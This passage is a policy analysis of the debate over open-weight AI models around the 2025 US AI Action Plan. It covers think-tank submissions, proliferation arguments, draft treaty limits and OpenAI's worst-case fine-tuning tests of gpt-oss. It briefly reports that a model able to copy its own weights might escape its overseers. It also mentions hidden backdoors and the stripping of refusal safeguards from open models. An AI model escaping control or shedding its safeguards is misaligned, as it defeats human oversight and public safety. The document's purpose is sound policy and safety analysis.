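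IFP did not explain how this team would serve its policy on open models, and it discussed open source and the institute in separate sections, neither of which mentions the other subject. The connection is still fairly clear. If the government supports open models except those with offence-favoured capabilities, somebody has to identify the exceptions, and a team that sees unreleased models could do so while the developer can still keep the weights private. IFP asked only that the team inform officials. It did not propose that developers wait for the results, or say who could stop a release.

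Some of the research that IFP wanted the government to fund would also reduce the risks from open models. IFP proposed a project as ambitious as the Human Genome Project to map how AI models process information, partly to find hidden backdoors. Success would make IFP's own prize conditions more realistic. It also proposed work on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took five years, and IFP hoped that AI could make such proofs practical for critical infrastructure. Code without exploitable flaws would resist attackers using either open or closed models, but most infrastructure runs on unverified code.

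The White House took up IFP's ideas on evaluation much more fully than its ideas on open source. Besides the testing by CAISI, the plan's text, as archived by AGORA, calls on federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. The plan has CAISI collaborate with national security agencies, whereas IFP wanted it to report directly to national security officials. The plan also includes a research programme on how models work internally, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This is close to IFP's suggestion of coordinating such work through the defence agencies. The plan does not mention formal verification.

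The plan endorses open models, but its five actions on them include neither of the measures IFP had proposed, which were prizes and a requirement that the NAIRR host American open models for free. Even on evaluation, it is hard to say how much IFP's submission contributed, because METR, IAPS and ARI had also asked for federal testing.

### Who controls AI

IFP valued open models mainly for innovation and national advantage. In separate March 2025 submissions, the Center for Democracy & Technology (a digital-rights group) and researchers at Stanford added an argument about power. Neither institution exists to reduce AI risk, and their arguments are useful mainly as a contrast with those of groups that do.

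Training a leading model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it. If everyone else has to use those companies' services, many employers, schools and publishers will depend on the same few systems. CDT (2025) called this a "monoculture" and warned that a handful of companies would decide what knowledge and expression the technology allows. A business or university that has a model's weights can change how the model behaves and keep using it without the developer's permission.

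This is a good argument about using AI but a weaker one about who gets to build it. Publishing one model's weights does not make the next model cheaper to train, and a company that publishes its models can stop at any time. By IFP's count, users downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times in one month in early 2025, so much of the open ecosystem depended on the decisions of one very large company. Those users were still freer than customers of a closed service, because Meta could not alter or withdraw their copies. But a flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product built on it, a danger CDT itself raised when it warned about backdoors in foreign models.

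Both submissions asked for federal investment in the NAIRR, which would address the cost of development more directly. The Stanford researchers wrote that giving universities, startups and public bodies computing power and data would help keep AI from being too concentrated in a few dominant corporations. The White House supported only a "lean" version of the NAIRR.

### Outside scrutiny

The two submissions also said that open models help research, including research on the models' own flaws. An outsider who has the weights can repeat an experiment on the same model, study its internal calculations, and retrain it to see what changes. The developer of a closed model can update it between experiments or close the researcher's account. CDT credited open models with enabling research on how models work internally and on watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify AI-written text. Mozilla's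 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* went further and described openness as a way to reach AI safety faster, through independent research, public scrutiny and lower barriers for new developers.

Stanford's proposals would also have given closed models some of the scrutiny that publishing weights allows. Its researchers wanted the government to make AI companies protect outsiders who test their systems in good faith, and wanted the Justice Department to promise not to prosecute such testing. They also proposed a system for reporting harmful AI behaviour. Developers would keep the weights, so testers would usually see only inputs and outputs and would miss what a study of the weights might reveal. Studying the weights also has limits, since IFP's remark about undetectable backdoors applies to models whose weights are public.

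### Open models without deregulation

CDT had asked the government to let developers publish weights and to police what companies do with AI. For example, it wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, to act against companies that sell AI systems unfit for their purpose or deceive customers about what those systems can do. The White House plan endorses open weights but calls for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to remove theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It would also limit AI funding for some states with strict AI laws.

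Samir Jain's statement for CDT, which Iyer collected, follows the same division. Jain approved of the plan's open-weight section, its support for evaluations and its attention to security. He objected to its pressure on states and to the removal of references to misinformation and other risks from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. He also wrote that the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". That complaint fits CDT's worry about monoculture, since officials who decide which models are unbiased enough for the government to buy could influence what AI systems tell everyone else.

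Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, gave a similar verdict in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, which credits the White House with "small steps in the right direction" on evaluations, research and open source. But the group's senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, called the removal of regulations a handout to entrenched technology companies. People who support open models because they help newcomers compete have reason to object if other parts of the plan help incumbents.

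Other supporters of open models welcomed the deregulation. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, approved of the open-weight section and the limits on funding for states. FAI's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) credits the White House with reversing the Biden administration's "hostility" to open models, which is an exaggeration, given NTIA's 2024 recommendation. FAI had also asked for changes to federal purchasing to promote open-source AI, but the White House left those out of its section on open models.

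FAI acknowledged the risks. It thought extremely powerful, autonomous AI systems might plausibly appear within 18 months and wanted the government to monitor the leading laboratories. Those laboratories had shared information voluntarily so far, but FAI thought they should not be allowed to withhold or delay it.

CDT and Public Knowledge also joined more than 90 organizations in a rival "People's AI Action Plan", launched shortly before the White House published its own. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, issued a launch statement that leaves concrete proposals to the members and does not mention open weights, so a group's signature is not evidence of its view on open models.

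### The objection from misuse

Publishing a model's weights gives power to startups and universities, but also to criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. The argument about concentration does not answer this objection. Many independent users are a good check on a company that wants to shape opinion, because no single user matters much. But if a model could help one person start an epidemic, a single malicious user could matter more than all the others.

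CDT replied that the evidence did not justify restrictions "at this time", much as NTIA had concluded in 2024. It accepted that open models carry risks, especially as the most capable ones improve, but argued that restricting them would sacrifice their benefits and leave open models to foreign developers without making the public safer. It wanted the government to monitor open models' capabilities, fund better tests, and consider what information developers should have to share, so that officials could tell if restrictions became necessary. CDT's position depends on that monitoring, because evidence from March 2025 cannot show that later models are safe to publish. CDT did not specify what finding would justify a restriction.

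On the same day, CDT and the Future of Life Institute made opposite requests about export controls. CDT asked that any controls on AI models exempt open ones, while the institute's Van Beek wanted no such exemption for the most dangerous models. Under CDT's exemption, a company that could not legally send a dangerous model's weights to one foreign customer could still post them online for everyone.

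The Stanford researchers opposed broad restrictions but accepted "targeted safeguards" against misuse. They wanted research on secure ways to share models, benchmarks for responsible openness, and better tracking and security measures. They preferred these to rigid liability rules, which they considered impractical for developers of open models. Strict liability for what others do with a downloaded model could deter developers from releasing models at all, but without any liability, developers have less reason to check what others could do with them.

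IFP conceded the most to the objection, since it excluded models with capabilities that favour offence from its support for open source. Its exception may cover many of the same models as the export controls Van Beek asked for, but IFP wrote only that such models "will need to be kept secure", without asking for a legal restriction.

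## Groups that objected on grounds of proliferation

The Institute for Progress focused mostly on supporting open models, except those that favour attackers. Several AI-safety groups worried more about the exceptions. They expected some models to be too dangerous to publish, which is a problem for a government that promotes open release in general. They call the danger proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control that here means the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more people and states.

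The argument runs as follows:

1. A capable enough AI model could help someone cause mass harm, for example by guiding a non-expert through making a pathogen.
2. A developer who publishes the model's weights gives that help to everyone, including people the developer would have turned away.
3. The developer cannot undo the publication.
4. The government should therefore not encourage developers to publish such models.

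The conclusion covers only models that could cause mass harm. Someone who accepts it can still support every open model published so far, if none is that capable. A critic of the White House's section also has to show that its encouragement of open models will extend to dangerous ones. One reason to expect this is that the section doesn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Another is that companies that build a business on open release now may resist a change of policy later.

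### The Center for AI Safety's conditional objection

The mildest objection appeared in July 2025 in *AI Safety Newsletter #60*, published by the Center for AI Safety. The nonprofit had organized a 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The newsletter approved of much of the plan and listed eight policies that would advance safety, including biosecurity measures and federal testing of frontier models. On open weights, it wrote that encouraging American companies to release models with dangerous capabilities "would be a bad policy", but that the plan's specific actions "stop short of that". Those actions mostly support academic researchers through the National AI Research Resource, and academics are unlikely to develop frontier models.

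The centre thus accepted the general case against publishing dangerous models and doubted only that the plan would lead to their publication. The plan's wording mostly supports that doubt. Three of the five actions involve the NAIRR, including the one on improving the market for compute, in which the text archived by AGORA gives the NAIRR pilot a part. Writing in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert also called the White House's remarks on open models "limited". He had helped write a comment on the plan for Ai2, which develops open models.

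The newsletter left out NTIA's meetings to spread open models among smaller businesses. The meetings do not fit its description, because they would encourage firms to use open models rather than release them. More customers could still make release more attractive to an undecided company, so the meetings might have some of the effect that the centre called bad policy, though probably a small one.

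A more serious gap is that the Center for AI Safety quoted the White House's statement that release is "fundamentally up to the developer" without objecting to it or proposing that anyone else decide. If publishing some models would be harmful enough that the government must not encourage it, someone has to decide what happens when a company wants to publish one anyway.

The same issue of the newsletter contained evidence that the problem was becoming practical. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT agent, which can operate its own virtual computer. It was the first system OpenAI had treated as posing "high" biological and chemical risk. By OpenAI's definition, such a system could give non-experts meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

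OpenAI's safeguards included training the system to refuse dangerous requests, running constant filters on its use, monitoring its reasoning and acting against abusive users. OpenAI would lose most of these if it published the weights. The newsletter did not connect this news with its comment on open weights. OpenAI's rating was also the company's judgement of its own product, and it does not prove that anyone could have made a weapon with the system. It does suggest that, in the month the plan came out, at least one closed model was close to the kind the centre would not want the government to encourage companies to publish.

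### Exports of the full AI stack

The centre complained separately and more sharply about exports, writing in a heading that the plan "forgoes AI nonproliferation". The White House wants to sell America's "full AI technology stack", from chips to models and applications, to every country willing to join an American alliance, arguing that these countries might otherwise buy from China. The centre replied that such exports could give malicious actors dangerous capabilities unless the United States makes sure that buyers adopt strong security standards. It saw the policy as a further retreat from the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of Biden-era export rules meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading abroad.

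The two complaints concern different ways a capability can spread. An exporter knows the customer and can make security a condition of the sale, as the centre suggested. A developer who posts weights online has no customer to impose conditions on, so publication is harder to control than exports. The centre still criticized exports more strongly, probably because the White House committed itself to exporting the stack, while its actions on open models were mild.

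### Chips and weights in the nonproliferation strategy

Four months earlier, the centre's advocacy arm had applied the word nonproliferation only to the supply of AI chips, not to weights. In March 2025 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* summarized the group's recommendations to the White House. It proposed that the government tighten export controls, require technology that verifies where advanced chips are, and license their sale. It suggested that the government might also refocus the AI Safety Institute on enforcing export controls, whereas METR, IAPS and ARI wanted the institute to do testing. The Action Fund also asked for stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers, which would let officials know what was coming but would not stop a release.

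The Action Fund took its framework from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states should deter one another from dangerous AI projects, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, and remain competitive.

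Their idea of nonproliferation extends well beyond chips. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, they also want governments and companies to protect model weights as carefully as classified intelligence, and want developers to build in measures that detect and block malicious use, which they compare to the screening of DNA orders. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the security of the weights and much of the protection against malicious use.

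In the longer "expert version" of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang stress that a developer cannot reverse an open release. They propose a red line for open-weight "AI virologists", meaning models with an expert's skill in working with viruses. This would not affect most open models, and it could catch a small biological model that a limit on computing power would miss. But before a developer releases a model, somebody would have to decide whether its skill amounts to a virologist's.

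Chip controls would do little in that case because, as ARI had pointed out, designing a virus does not require thousands of copies of a model. The Action Fund's summary therefore omits the measure most relevant to the danger that prompted the red line.

Varun Krovi, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged policymakers to put the whole strategy "into action". The group would presumably oppose publishing the weights of a model with expert-level virology skills. That does not mean it opposes the July plan's whole section on open-weight models, since it could oppose such a release and still support open models that fall below that level.

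### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2024 comment

In March 2024, sixteen months before the plan, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) sent NTIA a comment on open weights. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that spent most of its history on technical research into keeping very capable AI under human control, then turned mainly to policy. In the comment, MIRI emphasized that a developer cannot reverse a release, and combined this with a claim that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

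MIRI conceded that AI systems at the time were probably not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. For later systems, it wanted to set a precedent that developers could publish weights only if they were confident that doing so would not cause significant harm. This would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas NTIA's own report, a few months later, put it on those who wanted restrictions.

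MIRI described what could justify such confidence about misuse. Evaluators, including some from outside the company, would try to get the model's help with dangerous tasks such as developing a biological weapon, using every feasible technique to improve its performance. If they had good reason to think they had drawn out its full abilities, and it still gave no meaningful help, the developer might consider the weights safe to release. If it did give such help, the developer should keep the weights private.

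MIRI then gave reasons to doubt the result. Users may later find new ways to fine-tune or prompt a model, or new software for connecting it to tools, that can bring out abilities the evaluators never saw. MIRI also thought the methods of the time could not rule out a dangerous capability, even after training. Taken strictly, this would prevent anyone from publishing a powerful model, because no developer could ever be confident enough, but MIRI did not draw that conclusion about the models of 2024. It acknowledged that open access lets many more researchers study how models work and how to make them safer, and counted this in favour of making current models more open.

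MIRI also warned in the comment that, even without malicious users, an AI system that could copy its own weights to another computer might escape the people responsible for it. MIRI thought that the leading companies might eventually learn to prevent this, but that smaller or more careless operators would be less likely to take the precautions. If a developer published such a model, safety would depend on the least careful person who ran it. MIRI wrote that current models probably lacked this ability, so the concern was about later ones.

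Two lines of research could make release safer. Some researchers are working on models that run only on particular chips, so a leaked copy is useless elsewhere. Others are trying to train models that are very hard to fine-tune for specified tasks. MIRI thought the second approach might one day make it safe to publish a model that lacked dangerous abilities, but would not help with one that already had them.

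MIRI wanted the government to promote limited research access to the internals of more dangerous models, for example through the NAIRR, without letting outsiders copy the weights. It therefore had reason to welcome the plan's support for the NAIRR, provided researchers got supervised access to the most capable systems.

MIRI had much more reason to object to the principle that release is up to the developer. It had written in 2024 that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented to them. It wanted the government to prevent AI releases that are against the public interest. This is the clearest conflict between MIRI's position and the July section, and it does not depend on what the five actions would do.

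### From limits on release to limits on training

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked for more government capacity, American technological leadership, coordination with China, and action on "restricting dangerous AI proliferation". Given its 2024 comment, MIRI probably meant this to include the publication of dangerous weights, but the phrase alone does not establish that, because proliferation can also refer to theft or chip exports.

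The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (May 2025) supported the AI Diffusion Framework and suggested, among other changes, revising how it defines controlled models in relation to open-weight ones. This matters because stopping a company from sending a closed model's weights abroad does little if foreigners can download an equally capable open model.

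The same month, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI set out the institute's wider strategy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They call the one closest to current policy "Light-Touch", because the government leaves companies largely free to develop and release what they like. On this path, they expect developers to publish highly capable models by default, which they think would drastically increase the risk from malicious actors. They rate the risks of misuse and of losing control of AI as high on this path.

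They prefer that governments build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use it. In the resulting "Halt", nobody would develop or deploy frontier systems until researchers had good reason to think the work could continue safely, which might take decades. Building the Off Switch would not itself forbid anyone to publish weights, but a Halt would leave no new frontier models to publish. It would presumably also stop developers from publishing frontier models they had already trained, since publishing a model is a way of deploying it.

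The most specific rules are in a draft treaty that other MIRI staff wrote with them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
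- Below 10^22 operations, a developer needs neither.

The ban starts at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order had required testing. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4×10^24 operations to train R1 and OpenAI about 5×10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models, so the ban would prevent developers from training another model at either scale. It would also apply to Evo 2, the biological model that falls below a 10^26 threshold.

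The limits apply to developers whether or not they plan to publish their weights. Developers could still train smaller models, and the coalition would let people keep using current AI. Organizations could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is enough to run many existing open models. A hospital could keep using a downloaded model, but so could someone who intended harm. Even a treaty this strict would not recover weights that developers have already published, so it would mainly prevent more capable successors.

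The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in its 2024 comment that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Its shift from limiting the release of models to limiting their training follows partly from this figure. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 1.6×10^24 in four years. Even if the leading companies kept a dangerous model private, many other developers could eventually train something like it and any of them could publish it, so limiting release would only delay the spread of the capability.

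The same trend threatens the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained at the limit they propose will be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect, potentially by a lot. They would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms, a far greater demand than asking a company to keep its weights private. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

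MIRI has explicitly objected to the open release of dangerous models. Its opposition to the July plan's section on open-weight models is an inference, because it set out its positions in a consultation under Biden, in documents that predate the plan, and in a treaty proposal about AI development as a whole. The inference is strong for the policy of leaving release decisions to developers but weak for the expansion of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

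### ControlAI and PauseAI

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, warns in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) that superintelligence would threaten the United States from the moment of its creation, whoever created it. The response, submitted on 14 March, does not mention open weights. Its argument implies that publishing them would make little difference, because keeping them secret would not keep the system under control.

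It proposes a licensing system that would nevertheless affect them a great deal. Developers would need a licence to train any model that takes more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit plans for reducing the model's risks and for shutting it down if those risks became unacceptable. Large data centres would also need a licence, and their operators would have to identify their customers. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose and keep any modifications within the safety rules. A safety board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

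These rules would be hard to enforce for an open-weight model, because the regulator could not reach private copies to check how people had modified them or to shut them down. A regulator that took its duties seriously would probably bar developers from publishing the weights of models above the threshold, or allow it only for models that seemed safe under any likely modification. ControlAI did not draw this conclusion itself.

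ControlAI would allow many other models. It supports "tool" or "narrow" AI, such as systems for cancer research, that lacks the abilities it considers dangerous. A developer could presumably publish such a model if it was small enough to need no licence. The regulator could still forbid particular abilities in small models, including breaking out of a computer environment and improving other AI systems. ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities does not include helping a user make a weapon, although its licences are meant to cover catastrophic risks more generally.

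PauseAI, an activist group, campaigns for an international pause on training the most powerful AI systems. A pause would prevent new frontier models, open or closed, so PauseAI presumably objects to government support for open ones. Like ControlAI's opposition to the July section, this objection is inferred from the group's general aims.

### Whether current models are dangerous enough

Defenders of the plan can accept the whole proliferation argument but reply that it did not yet apply. In July 2025, nobody had shown that an existing open model could help a non-expert cause mass harm, so on this view the government was encouraging useful and fairly harmless software. MIRI and NTIA both reached similar conclusions in 2024.

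The reply was reasonable at the time but works better as a defence of particular releases than of a general policy. The White House set no date or level of capability at which its encouragement would end. Closed models also indicate what open ones will soon be able to do. MIRI estimated in 2024 that open models were about two years behind, based on the time between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral 8x7B, which seemed about equally capable. Even with a two-year delay, an open model with the ChatGPT agent abilities that worried OpenAI would arrive by the middle of 2027. The estimate comes from a single pair of models, and in February 2026 *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, described open models as "rapidly closing the performance gap".

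The critics do not agree on what counts as dangerous, and they would treat DeepSeek's R1 differently. ControlAI would not require a training licence for it, because DeepSeek used fewer than 10^25 operations to train it. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale. Under MIRI's 2024 standard, R1's status would depend on whether evaluators could get dangerous help from it, and under Hendrycks's red line it would depend on the model's skill in virology. A government following the critics' advice would first have to choose among these tests.

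*Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing models in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and evidence that the model is safe. CFG, the European think tank that published the report, agrees that nobody can contain a model after its release, but it does not oppose open models in general. Like MIRI's 2024 comment, the proposal expects developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, which the White House did not ask for.

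### Restriction and concentrated control

Another reply is that some open models may become dangerous, but restricting them is dangerous too, because it gives the companies and governments that keep the weights power over everyone else. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter in August that calls for more competition in AI and for Americans to have greater control over the technology they rely on. The letter compares open-weight models to open-source software, which gave generations of engineers a common base to build on. Companies that sell services for running open models have a commercial interest in this argument, but CDT, which does not have that interest, had already made much the same case.

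Barnett and Scher addressed a related argument, that having many AI developers spreads power more evenly than a single government project would. They argued that current AI development seems likely to produce massive economic inequality despite the number of developers, and that someone could still seize power through methods such as extortion. They concluded that the net effect on the distribution of power was unclear. Their argument weakens the case for open models as a protection against tyranny, but it does not show that restricting them would be safer.

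They give the Halt a medium risk of locking the world into bad values or an authoritarian regime, the same as the Light-Touch path. They rate a national project, in which the American government races to control AI, as high on this risk and low on misuse. Their ratings imply that a government can keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and still make the abuse of power more likely. They prefer the Halt because they expect it to greatly reduce the other dangers.

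The importance of the reply about concentration depends on what governments restrict. If they forbid only the publication of dangerous models, a few companies can still build those models and sell access to them. The red line proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want America to stay competitive in AI while keeping dangerous weights secret, has this problem. A Halt would deny new frontier models to companies as well, but enforcing it would require a strong authority. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives most of that authority to the United States and China. They admit that it creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think current AI development creates more.

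Advocates of open models can also argue that hospitals and software companies could use them to prepare for attacks. Barnett and Scher discuss a broader form of this idea, heavy investment in technology that favours defence. They are pessimistic about it because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem to favour the attacker, as IFP had also warned. Their objection is weaker for software, so the argument about proliferation is strongest for models that help people make pathogens. Hendrycks and his co-authors also draw their red line there.

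The table lists what each group wrote about open weights separately from its view of the plan's section on them. It includes the Future of Life Institute because the institute's March request for export controls also rests on the argument about proliferation.

| Group or work | Position on open weights | Objection to the July 2025 section |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, July 2025 | Calls encouraging the release of dangerous models bad policy | Explicit but conditional, since it judges that the actions do not go that far |
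| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, March 2025 | None in its summary, which applies nonproliferation to chips | Inferred from its support for the strategy paper, and only for the most dangerous models |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | Explicit red line against open-weight AI virologists | Inferred, and only for models that cross the line |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2025 | Explicit request for export controls without an open-source exception | Inferred |
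| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, March 2024 | Explicit objection to releasing weights without confidence that they are safe | Inferred, most strongly against leaving release to the developer |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, March 2025 | Asks for limits on "dangerous AI proliferation" | Inferred |
| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Explicit warning about the open release of highly capable models | Inferred |
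| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Would forbid training above 10^24 operations, for open and closed models alike | Inferred |
| ControlAI, March 2025 | None, but its licences would be hard to reconcile with publishing large models | Inferred |
| PauseAI | General campaign for a pause on training the most powerful systems | Inferred |

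## Whether evaluation can govern a model that cannot be recalled

Almost every group in this debate wants someone to test AI models for dangerous abilities, but they disagree about how much testing can achieve when the developer plans to release the weights publicly.

A developer that gets a bad evaluation result before release can postpone publication, retrain the model to weaken the dangerous ability, publish a less capable version, or keep the weights and sell access through an API. After publication, software companies, health agencies and DNA suppliers can still use the result to decide what to prepare for, and the developer may decide not to publish a stronger successor because of it. But nobody can use it to change the copies people already have.

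The developer of a closed model can monitor its use after release and might notice, for example, that several accounts are asking for parts of the same dangerous procedure, so testing before release does not have to be perfect. Once other people run an open-weight model themselves, its developer can no longer monitor that use, so testing before release has to find dangers that monitoring might otherwise have caught.

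Investigators can still detect some misuse by examining attacks on victims. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Detecting a cyberattack helps the next target, but the first sign of an attack with a pathogen might be an outbreak.

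### The same result on two dates

Suppose an American company plans to publish the weights of a new model on 1 June. Evaluators run an uplift experiment of the kind METR described and find that volunteers with no laboratory training who use the model get much further through steps related to making a biological weapon than other volunteers who use a search engine. The evaluators report the result either on 1 May or on 1 July.

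On 1 May, the company still controls every copy. METR, IAPS and ARI could take the result to the company and to federal officials and ask for a delay, but the company could refuse because CAISI works through voluntary agreements. ARI's proposed condition on federal contracts would add some pressure if the government adopted it. The Institute for Progress would presumably not support this model, because the ability favours attackers, and could suggest a prize for a version without it. CDT, which opposed restrictions based on the evidence available in early 2025, would have to decide whether this new evidence was strong enough to justify them.

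The critics would not leave the choice to the company. The export controls that the Future of Life Institute proposed would in practice make publication illegal if the government put the model on its list. If the model had an expert's skill with viruses, it would also cross the red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would want the government to prevent the release. But unless these proposals become law, the critics would also have to persuade the company not to release the model.

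By 1 July, people all over the world have downloaded the model. The company can take down its copy, and hosting sites and cloud providers can stop offering theirs. This would keep the model from most ordinary businesses, but not from someone who had saved the file. DNA suppliers could screen for the sequences that worried the evaluators, and health agencies could stock tests and treatments. The Institute for Progress could ask the government to fund defensive research with the same weights. The Future of Life Institute's chip controls would help only on chips that already had the mechanism, and MIRI's limits on training could prevent only a more capable successor.

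In July, most of the groups would therefore have to rely on similar measures, whatever they had wanted in May. They disagree mainly about who should decide before release, and on what evidence. A false alarm in May might delay the company by a few weeks and lose it some customers, whereas no later decision can undo a mistaken release. This is a strong argument for testing first, but it depends on evaluators finding the danger in time.

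### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open models often report how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. This matters for ordinary users but is little help in predicting what a determined attacker can do. Federal evaluators at CAISI wrote in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust those are. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported that Hugging Face already hosted thousands of versions of advanced open models without their safeguards.

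A more useful test measures how dangerous someone could make the model by altering it. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, shortly after the AI Action Plan appeared. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, more dangerous. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. It trained one version to almost never refuse an unsafe request, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It did not release any of these versions.

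OpenAI compared the altered models with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "high" risk, and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The company had applied the "high" level to ChatGPT agent's biological abilities.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues used four sets of questions from OpenAI and four from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. One of OpenAI's sets asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The ordinary gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not show what an altered version could do. The version altered for biology scored above the 20 per cent that OpenAI used as its approximate baseline for human experts.

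The altered model was less impressive on other tests. It fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four test sets and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's questions, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

The strongest sign that gpt-oss added something new came from a test based on biologists' own laboratory procedures, which were not available online. Both the ordinary and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the Chinese models. On most of the biology tests, however, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

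Extra training in hacking hardly helped. In simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints, including o3. The altered model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking problem to solve three quarters of them. An attacker might manage that many on a private copy of a program, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

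OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the high level in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

This is good evidence that a developer can test an open model before release much as an attacker might use it, but weaker evidence that gpt-oss was safe. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and none measured whether a novice could complete that work in a laboratory. The training sets were fairly small and the tools simple, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a better effort might draw out more capability. They also didn't give the Chinese models the same malicious training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what an attacker could already do with those models.

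Wallace and colleagues raised a more general problem with comparing each new model to those already available, the kind of comparison NTIA used to assess marginal risk in 2024. One developer might show that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, and a rival might then show the same about the next. After enough releases, open models could become highly risky without any single release looking like a large step. To avoid this, an evaluator also needs an absolute limit on risk that doesn't change when another developer releases a model.

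OpenAI had such a limit, but it set the limit itself, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Özcan and her co-authors at CFG, the think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, objected that developers have no shared standard for release. They noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

Özcan and colleagues also cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the United Kingdom, which warned that future open-weight models are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. Because this warning is about future models, it does not contradict OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might reach the high level if progress continued at a similar pace.

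### Filtering what a model learns

If evaluators find a dangerous ability before release, the developer could try to publish a version without it. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because the knowledge remains in the model and someone could recover it. Some researchers therefore want developers to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argued that filtering the data in this way builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. An attacker who wanted the missing knowledge would have to teach it to the model, which should take more data, money and skill than removing the model's refusals. If the method works well enough, a developer whose model did badly in an evaluation could train a filtered model and publish that one later. This would be expensive because the developer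 would have to restart pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, for which it filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved the data from several sources related to biology. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but found no substantial difference. That result does not refute *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI only reduced the biology data, and a capable model may learn enough from what remains. Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible benefit, which is that an attacker might not gain much by putting the data back if reducing it made so little difference.

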